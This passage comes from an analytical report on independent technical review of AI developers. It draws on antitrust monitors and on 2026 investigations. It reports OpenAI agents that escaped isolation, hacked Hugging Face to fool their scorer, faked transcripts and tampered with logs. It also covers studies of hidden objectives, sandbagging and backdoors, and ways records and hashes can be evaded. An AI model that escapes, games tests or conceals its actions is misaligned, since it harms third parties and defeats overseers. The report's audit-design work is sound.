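Most of the judgment was due to expire in November 2007. California and several other states asked the court to extend it to 2012, arguing that it had done little to reduce Microsoft's dominance. The Justice Department opposed the request. In January 2008 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended the judgment by two years because the documentation was so late, and said she did not intend this as a punishment. After a further extension, the judgment expired in May 2011.

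The Justice Department said at the time that the judgment had protected rival software and stopped the conduct that led to the lawsuit. By then people could choose among several strong web browsers. Critics could reply that Windows still ran on most personal computers and that the main threats to Microsoft came from the web and mobile phones. It is hard to say how much the judgment helped those rivals, because nobody knows what Microsoft would have done without it.

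The committee could have done its job well even if the judgment achieved little, because its engineers could determine whether a protocol description was correct but not whether publishing it would bring new competitors into the market.

Much of the praise for the committee also comes from people who worked on the case. Arnao and colleagues rely heavily on an article by Jay Himes, Jason Nieh and Ron Schnell. Schnell had been the committee's general manager, and Himes had run the antitrust bureau in the New York attorney general's office, one of the plaintiffs. They knew the work well, but they also had reason to think it worthwhile.

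### Google's search committee

The Google search judgment of December 2025 provides for a five-member committee. The federal government chooses the chair, a group of states led by Colorado chooses one member, and Google chooses another. Those three then choose the remaining two. Either side can object to a candidate only for lacking the required expertise or independence.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave this committee broad access. On reasonable notice, its members can interview any Google employee, copy any document in an employee's possession and get reasonable access to any system that employees can use. They can also "study, interrogate, and interact with" Google's source code and algorithms. Access to systems could be more valuable than access to code, because it covers the records of what the code did.

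The committee reports to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years and every six months after that. It must tell the plaintiffs immediately if it has reason to believe that Google is breaking the judgment or trying to get around it. Google can challenge the committee's recommendations before the judge.

No court can make the committee's members testify about matters related to the judgment. The two sides agreed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 14 August to propose similar protection for the committee's staff, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Reviewers can work more freely if they don't expect to spend months being cross-examined. But in the engineer's case, this protection might force a prosecutor who wanted to use the reviewer's discoveries at trial to prove them through another witness.

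The committee could not use its powers straight away. Most of the dates below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | The court issues its final judgment | 0 |
| 21 January 2026 | The court appoints the first three members | 47 |
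| 30 March | The three members have signed the agreements they need and start work in full | 115 |
| 14 April | Google sends the plaintiffs its first draft of an agreement on source code | 130 |
| 27 April | The committee formally demands documents about Google's existing licences | 143 |
| 1 May | Google delivers a first set of documents, and the three members name their choices for the last two seats | 147 |
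| 4 May | The source-code agreement is still unsigned | 150 |

From January to March, the plaintiffs, Google and the three members negotiated the terms of service, confidentiality and indemnity. In February, PYMNTS reported a dispute about workload and pay. The members then set up a legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and created a secure digital workspace.

They also needed a security plan for Google's confidential information. On 2 April the plaintiffs passed on the committee's request for Google's advice on security standards, a list of relevant laws and an interview with an employee who knew the subject. Google said it had identified the right person, but a month later it had not named that person or supplied any of the information.

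This is the plaintiffs' account, and Google did not cause every delay. By 4 May the plaintiffs had spent almost three weeks reviewing Google's draft of the source-code agreement. Google delivered its first documents within four days of the committee's formal demand.

In June, Judge Amit Mehta said that Google deserved more information about the technical committee, but predicted that the two sides could resolve future disputes "very quickly", according to May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. At the end of July, the U.S. Department of Justice reported that questions about staff testimony, indemnity and later employment were still open. The two sides had settled two of them by mid-August. Google has also accused the federal and state governments of seeking measures that go beyond the court's remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says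 DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

A ruling in the separate case over Google's advertising technology let the company keep that business but required it to appoint another overseer, an antitrust monitor (Hale, 2026, *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules*).

### What the timetable means for an urgent review

Mehta had expected the search committee to take a year to set up, and gave the judgment a six-year term to allow for this. An interim review of the engineer's allegation could not wait a year. The committee needed more than 16 weeks to start work in full, while Lee Hollaar, the special master who compared two companies' source code in Michigan, had 18 weeks for his whole job.

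Some of the delay would not recur, because a reviewer checking one allegation would not need a human resources department or have to write licences for Google's competitors. But the AI developer would still want to negotiate confidentiality, security and access to code, and its lawyers could reasonably argue that leaked model weights would do more damage than most other leaked software.

The easiest way to save time would be to agree on these terms before anyone makes an allegation. A regulator or a group of developers could approve a standard confidentiality agreement, set security rules and keep a list of engineers who have already passed conflict checks. The company could still object to a particular reviewer, but the two sides would not have to draft every document from scratch.

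The reviewer should also start before getting access to the code. The Google committee received documents before it had an agreement on source code. A reviewer at an AI developer could likewise begin with scheduling records and access logs, and might then not need to read most of the code. Copying the logs early and sealing the copy, as under an English imaging order, would preserve them while the lawyers negotiated.

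### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Britain avoided the set-up problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, by keeping a reviewer permanently in place. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government. Officials worried that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on or disrupt British networks. The centre is a standing form of interim review because there had been no formal finding that Huawei had helped China do either.

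Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who needed high-level British security clearance. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected to Huawei employees checking Huawei's products. The government responded by setting up an oversight board, later chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Outside auditors checked each year that the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters.

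The centre's engineers could read Huawei's source code, but telecoms equipment runs binary code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. A reviewer can confirm that the equipment runs the code they read by compiling the source independently and checking that the result is identical to the installed file.

The centre could not do this reliably, because Huawei's process for building its software was too complicated and inconsistent. In its 2018 report, the oversight board said it could not be confident that the source code the centre had examined was the code running in British networks. Partly for this reason, the board gave "only limited assurance" that the risks to national security were under control. A year later it reported no material progress on the problems it had raised.

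The engineers did make useful discoveries. In one product for mobile phone masts, they found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Such duplication makes security flaws hard to fix, because a programmer who repairs one copy may miss the others. The 2019 report attributed such defects to poor engineering, and the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

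The centre had been open for more than seven years when the board gave its warning in 2018, so long experience and access to source code were not enough. The warning also did not settle whether Britain should use the equipment. In July 2020 the government ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions had disrupted the company's supply of chips.

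A reviewer could face the same mismatch in the engineer's case. The developer might show the reviewer logging software that correctly records every prompt, while the machines that ran the hidden model used a different version. The reviewer would need to examine the software on those machines and check the records of what was installed there on the dates in question.

### Meta's housing advertisements

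A reviewer's job is much easier when the two sides have agreed exactly what to measure. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, which owns Facebook, and settled the same day. The department alleged that Meta's system for choosing who saw housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

Meta agreed to build a system to reduce the difference between the people an advertiser had targeted and the people who saw the advertisement. For example, if women made up half of the eligible audience but accounted for only 30% of the views, the system should adjust who saw the advertisement next. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimated the racial mix of an audience statistically.

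The settlement required an independent reviewer to verify the results, and required Meta to supply any information the reviewer needed. The consultancy Guidehouse became the reviewer. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets. By the end of that year, the difference had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the advertisements covered when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. The oversight was to last until June 2026.

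Guidehouse had to check the figures against the targets, not decide whether Meta's system was fair in general or why the company had designed it as it did. But the two sides took more than six months after the settlement to agree on those targets, even though both wanted a deal.

A system can also meet a target without doing much for the people it should help. Basileal Imana and colleagues, who tested Meta's system from outside, reported in 2025 that it reduced the differences but raised advertisers' cost of reaching each person, so the same budget showed housing advertisements to fewer people. They also pointed out that the settlement counted views rather than individuals, and would have let Meta close a gap by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group.

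Part of the engineer's allegation would suit this approach. An attorney general and an AI developer could agree to have the reviewer count how many computing jobs from certain dates had no matching log entries. That would give both sides a clear result to argue about. But the count would not cover runs on other dates, and even a high count would not show what the executives were doing.

### When companies resist

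A company can have good reasons to resist a reviewer. Before the search judgment, Google (2025) argued that the plaintiffs' proposal for unlimited compliance reports, interviews and document requests was unreasonable. Answering a reviewer's questions takes engineers away from their usual work, and every extra person with access to confidential code makes a leak more likely.

Arnao and colleagues argue that Google also profits from delay because it can carry on as usual until a dispute ends, and that search and its advertising bring in more than half of the company's annual revenue. Two of the contributors work for DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which stand to gain from strict enforcement. Their argument is still plausible, although a slow reply may only mean that a large company's lawyers are checking everything.

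The incentives would differ in an interim review. An innocent AI developer would often want the reviewer to finish quickly, especially if rumours of the allegation were reaching customers or investors. Executives with something to hide would prefer to argue about the review's terms until the logs expired. But a slow response would be only weak evidence of guilt, because cautious lawyers can also delay an innocent company's response.

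France has fined a company partly for failing to cooperate with its reviewer. In 2020 the French competition authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith with news publishers over payment for their content, and in 2021 it fined the company €500 million for disobeying. Google made binding commitments in June 2022, and an independent firm, acting as monitoring trustee, was to check that it kept them. In March 2024 the authority fined Google another €250 million for breaking several of these commitments, including its duty to cooperate with the trustee.

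The authority also found that Google had used publishers' content to train the model behind its chatbot Bard without telling them or the authority. Google agreed not to contest the facts but called the fine disproportionate.

Because cooperation was a separate duty, the authority could punish Google for failing to help the trustee as well as for how it treated publishers. An order for an interim review would need a similar duty, since nobody would yet have found any other wrongdoing to punish. But the fine came 21 months after the commitments and was less than 0.1% of the 2023 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A modest daily penalty for delay would probably speed up an urgent review more than a large fine two years later.

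The company's opponents can also slow the process. In a separate case that the game company Epic Games brought over Google's app store, a technical committee accepted Google's plan to put rival app stores on a page separate from its own store's search results. Epic said the committee's reasons were inconsistent with the trial record, and the two companies asked the judge to rule on the dispute, according to MLex's *Google, Epic raise app store antitrust compliance dispute with US judge* (2026). The attorney general or the engineer might likewise dispute a clean report.

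Help from the company can also obstruct a review. A reviewer new to a company needs employees to explain where the records are and how the systems fit together. In the engineer's case, the two executives might choose or manage those employees. The reviewer should therefore decide whom to interview, including junior staff who run the scheduling system, and should hire enough engineers to test the answers. The Google judgment lets the committee question any employee "without restraint or interference by Google", and employees can bring their own lawyers. An AI developer's staff would need at least that much protection to contradict their bosses safely.

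## Outside investigators at AI developers in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine confidential records of an accident it had admitted eight days earlier. No court or regulator had ordered this interim review or made a finding against the company. The review is the closest precedent so far for a confidential technical inspection of an AI developer.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but hundreds of them began communicating, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found evidence of its role on 20 July and announced it the next day.

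### The terms of the OpenAI review

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at the company that evening. Google's technical committee, by comparison, took months to start full work.

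The investigators had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. They published their report on 26 August.

OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them only for testing;
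- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they collaborated, and how; and
- whether the design of the test contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover whether the agents had behaved like this before, whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour. It also did not cover the company's own performance, including its safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes.

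By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. They also had a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and had talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

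METR took no payment. OpenAI did let the investigators use its models for free, and they estimated that they used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the review, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 word for word in the public one, to protect its intellectual property. The published report says at the start that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers of such a statement can learn whether important evidence is missing without the company revealing its secrets, but they have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important.

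### Checking for missing records

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the known steps in the break-in. That is a natural way for a security team to search, but it can miss activity nobody knows about yet.

To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agents that had written only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

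OpenAI then used a broader rule, collecting the transcripts from the test that mentioned the message board during the main week, about 1,200 in total. When the investigators repeated their check, they found the likely author of 99 messages out of 100. Some transcripts were incomplete, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the board's activity.

A reviewer of the engineer's allegation could use the same method. If the cloud provider supplied a list of computing jobs, the reviewer could pick some at random and look for them in the developer's records. The method depends on having one record that the company did not select. At OpenAI, that record was the message board.

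The agents had also falsified some of the evidence, faking entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, part of an effort to fool the program that scored the test. The investigators saw no sign of more serious tampering but could not rule it out. When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents already had enough control over the underlying system to alter the board. A reviewer at an AI developer may therefore have to check whether the models, as well as the staff, changed the logs.

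### The missing model and the AI assistants

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not question or run. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use the model either. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, four days before the agreement.

Shutting down a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the test with easier tasks, for instance, to see whether the agents still cheated. A future agreement could require the developer to keep a locked-down copy of the model that a reviewer can test under supervision.

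The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This is the OpenAI model that ran the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident.

It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators caught no deliberate lies, but they were not confident that they would have noticed any.

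Using another company's model would reduce this conflict of interest, but could mean sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. A reviewer could instead run an openly available model on the developer's computers, though that model might be less capable.

### What the outsiders added

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring program. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board, but they believed that the program would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never turned on that check. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published shortly after OpenAI's announcement, had described the attack as an attempt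 to steal the answers.

The investigators also estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did so.

OpenAI published its own report the same day. It was 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report was 91, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI acknowledged that the outside review had informed its analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

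OpenAI's report gives much more information about the company's own conduct. It explains that agents had built an earlier message board during training in May. On 26 June, agents taking the same hacking test gained administrator control of an internal software service. A security alert the next day led staff to agents misusing the service, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents kept using the service heavily until it failed on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the problems it had identified and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for handling such incidents had not understood the importance of the agents' messages. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have prompted it to respond sooner.

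So OpenAI itself published the most embarrassing facts about the company. It deserves some credit for that, but the outside investigators had no mandate to check whether it had left anything out. In the engineer's case, the main question is how the company's executives acted. A reviewer working under the same terms as OpenAI's investigators could have described what the hidden model did, but could not have investigated whether the company's safeguards had failed or who was responsible.

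Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt the agents received. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, did not print it either, but they reported that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one intended method and warned that any other method would fail.

### Who controlled the review

Critics said OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one. They objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed only to a short list of questions and kept the power to edit the answers, and that it could decide whether to invite the same investigators after its next accident.

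The investigators conceded part of this but stood by their conclusions. They wrote that they knew a review might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

In OpenAI's defence, it invited the investigators back twice, answered their questions and gave them far more data than they had at first. The investigators discovered the faked transcript entries only on their third visit. A limited outside report is also better than the company's account alone, as the new explanation of the agents' motive shows.

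But the investigators had no right to return. After the first visit, they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the quicker option of proceeding without the broader data, and changed course only after its own check confirmed how much was missing. Otherwise, the public report would have relied on less than a third of the activity. A company that was hiding something could have let the investigators finish without the missing data.

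### METR's proposal for deeper investigations

METR had asked for much more on 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. It proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

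The table compares the access METR proposed with what the investigators had at OpenAI.

| Access METR proposed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Read complete transcripts, or use the test environments to reconstruct the incident | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
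| Search the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |
| For the deepest investigations, remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes | None, for the same reason |

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI review was one of these narrower investigations.

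The proposal is designed for models that misbehave, whereas the engineer alleges that people misused a model. Searching the training data would probably reveal little about such misuse. The reviewer would find the executives' messages and any written approval for a confidential test more useful, but these are not on METR's list.

### Private reports and public conclusions

METR had already tried an arrangement that did not depend on a particular incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop.

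Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

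This gave the companies control over their confidential evidence but not over METR's conclusions. The same arrangement would suit an attorney general, who needs to know whether the engineer was right but does not need to publish the developer's technical secrets.

Other terms would be unsuitable for reviewing an accused company. Any participant could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, even if it left because it disliked its private report. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the project's design, and that it had sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. In the engineer's case, the agreement should at least require the reviewer to tell the attorney general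 if the company withdraws.

### Wider access at Anthropic

Later agreements with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave investigators more access. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate several incidents from cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had connected to the open internet. It promised to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let its employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement was for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it.

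In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their conclusions.

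Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication or redact anything, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access. This time Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR could disclose this and freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

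The heavier redactions probably reflect the deeper access, since evaluators who see more secrets have more to leave out. The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

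Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, warned in September against expecting too much of such work. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Parts of the engineer's allegation are easier to check, such as whether the unreleased model ran on a particular date without leaving the usual log entries.

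## What a technical inspection could establish

### Whether the model ran

The easiest part of the engineer's allegation to check is whether the unreleased model ran at all, because large models need expensive chips and the company has to account for them. A reviewer could reconcile the computing records much as an auditor reconciles a bank balance. A cluster of 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours available each day. If logged jobs used 21,000 of them and 2,000 were idle, the other 1,000 would need an explanation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, includes this kind of reconciliation among the records an auditor might request.

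Checking the company's accounts of its chip use works better for detecting the training of a model than the use of one. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but two executives could probably use a finished model on 16 chips. At a company with 100,000 chips, that is 0.016% of capacity, which is probably smaller than the ordinary errors in the accounts. The executives could also have labelled the runs as a security test. The reviewer would therefore need to examine individual jobs, starting with those run on the dates on the engineer's screenshots.

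A cloud provider's bill is a good independent check only if it varies with use. A company that reserves machines for a year may pay the same whether they are busy or idle. The reviewer would then need the provider's data on activity, such as each machine's network traffic. A developer that owns its data centres may have no outside record except the electricity bill, which is far too coarse to show whether 16 chips were in use.

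Account and permission records could connect a run to a person and show who gave that person access to the model. But several engineers may share the account that runs automated jobs, and an executive could ask an assistant to log in. An administrator might also be able to delete the entries. Many companies buy their login service from another firm, which keeps its own record of each sign-in. The reviewer could compare the company's records with that firm's records, the building's entry records and the history on the person's laptop.

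### Which model it was

The company might give the reviewer a model to test and say it is the one in the screenshots. The reviewer could check this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same hash. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that developers regularly check the models they are running against reference hashes.

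If the company recorded a hash when the job ran, the reviewer could confirm that the stored model is the same file. A mismatch would need an explanation but would not prove tampering, because engineers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash. A match does not cover the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before a conversation. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could change these instructions without changing the model.

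The two executives might also control the list of reference hashes. If so, they could replace an entry along with the model. A developer could guard against this by regularly sending the list to an outsider, such as a regulator. Sharing the list would give away no secrets, since nobody can work out a model from its hash. But the list would cover only the versions the company chose to put on it.

Training records would matter if the executives had altered the model, for instance by training it to accept requests that the public version refuses. The reviewer would look for the extra training data and saved copies of the model from before and after. Complete records are currently impractical. According to Banerjee and Aarne, they might have to include the model's weights, the data and the settings at every step of training, which would take an enormous amount of storage. Training is also partly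 random, so an auditor who repeats a run may get a different model.

Even small gaps in the training records could matter. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Backups could fill some gaps, as could data sellers' delivery records.

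### What the executives used it for

If prompts and outputs survive, the reviewer has to establish that neither a person nor the model has changed them. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the July incident (Greenblatt, 2026).

Developers can make changes to a log easier to detect by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. Anyone who edits or deletes an entry then breaks the chain, unless they can rebuild every later entry. Storage that lets people add data but never overwrite it gives further protection. Neither method helps if the system never made an entry, as the engineer alleges. The best independent record may then be the model's answers themselves, if the executives pasted them into emails or sent them outside the company.

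The reviewer could also test the screenshots. A language model produces text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. With the model and the full prompt, the reviewer could calculate how likely the model was to produce the answer in the screenshot. A very unlikely answer would suggest that someone had edited the text or used another model. A likely one would support the engineer, though a related model might give similar results, and the screenshot might leave out part of the prompt.

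Staff interviews are most useful for explaining the other records and for finding systems that nobody has mentioned. An employee might know that a group of machines was missing from the official inventory, or remember who asked for an exception to the logging rules. But employees can forget, protect a colleague or agree on a story beforehand, so the reviewer should interview them separately, after reading the relevant messages and access records. The reviewer should also look for former employees who no longer depend on the company.

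The reviewer should speak to the engineer first. Someone who saw the system may remember details that are not in the screenshots, such as a folder name or the wording of an error message. If the reviewer writes these down before the company hears them, and later finds them in the company's systems, they are good evidence that the engineer had seen those systems. They would not show that the engineer had understood the purpose of the runs.

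### Records that a company chose not to keep

A developer may have deleted its prompts and outputs, or never stored them, for honest reasons such as customer privacy. The US Department of Justice (2026) now instructs federal prosecutors to look at that choice. The instruction is part of guidance, announced on 3 December 2026, on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI.

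In the memorandum, Attorney General Todd Blanche tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI system did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, writes that prosecutors might ask, among other things, whether independent staff can reconstruct an AI agent's actions across the company's systems and those of other firms, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

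The memorandum also discusses zero data retention, where a model's provider does not store customers' prompts and outputs. Prosecutors should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks of the work, and whether the company kept other evidence. A bank that let an AI agent move money without keeping any record of its instructions would presumably find that choice harder to justify than a shop that used a chatbot to write advertisements.

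None of this compels a developer to keep logs. According to its cover page, quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular way of keeping records. Prosecutors may decide that a company's controls were poor without treating that as proof of criminal intent. They may also give a company credit for a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct, particularly if it detected the problem early enough for the company to fix and report it.

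The memorandum gives outsiders no right to inspect anything, and it does not bind the state attorney general in the engineer's case. But it gives any developer expecting an eventual federal investigation a reason to keep records that an outsider can follow, and an interim reviewer could use the same records. The incentive will be weak if companies see little risk of federal prosecution, and federal enforcement against companies has declined since 2025.

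### Looking for hidden behaviour

Tests of the model could show what it can do, such as search an official's past for embarrassing material, but not whether anyone had asked it to. Questioning the model about its earlier work would usually be useless too, because a model has no memory of past conversations unless the company stores one for it.

Testing becomes more relevant if the executives trained the model to serve them secretly. Samuel Marks and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scorer that rates answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the planted objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read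 the answers as a customer would, did not.

The result suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team had the narrower access, and it might have failed for other reasons. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, complicates that conclusion. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

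The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did worse than the best tool. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model, and the average across the tools was 22.2% for the hardest type.

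One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The same method might expose a model that secretly served two executives.

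This is more hopeful than the view of Banerjee and Aarne, who think tests without access to a model's weights are unlikely to find even a basic backdoor. Both could be right, because most of the behaviours in *AuditBench* can appear in fairly ordinary conversations, whereas a backdoor might respond only to a password that no tester would guess. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current agent would probably do better. None of the tools gave the agent the tested model's training data, which the successful teams in the earlier experiment had.

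Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, so the experiment cannot show how often the agent would accuse a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models for this reason. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to seem less dangerous. One team trained two models to sandbag unless the prompt contained a password, and three others to have harmless odd habits instead, such as using double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell the two kinds apart.

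The investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and flagged all three harmless ones, largely because the harmless models had odd habits that looked suspicious. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the investigators still classified only two of the five correctly.

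The experiment is too small to give a reliable error rate, and the first team was trying hard to mislead the second. An innocent AI developer would not be doing that, but its unreleased models could easily have unexplained quirks. A reviewer should hesitate to treat a quirk as support for the engineer's allegation unless the computing or access records also support it.

### Four levels of assurance

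Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much an audit can support. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor has to take on trust. The costs below are their rough estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks | Queries to the model and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
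| 2 (moderate) | Months | Samples of logs, computing records and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models and relevant records, with authority to examine any area of concern | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
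| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Level 3 access plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | New methods of evasion and chips compromised before delivery |

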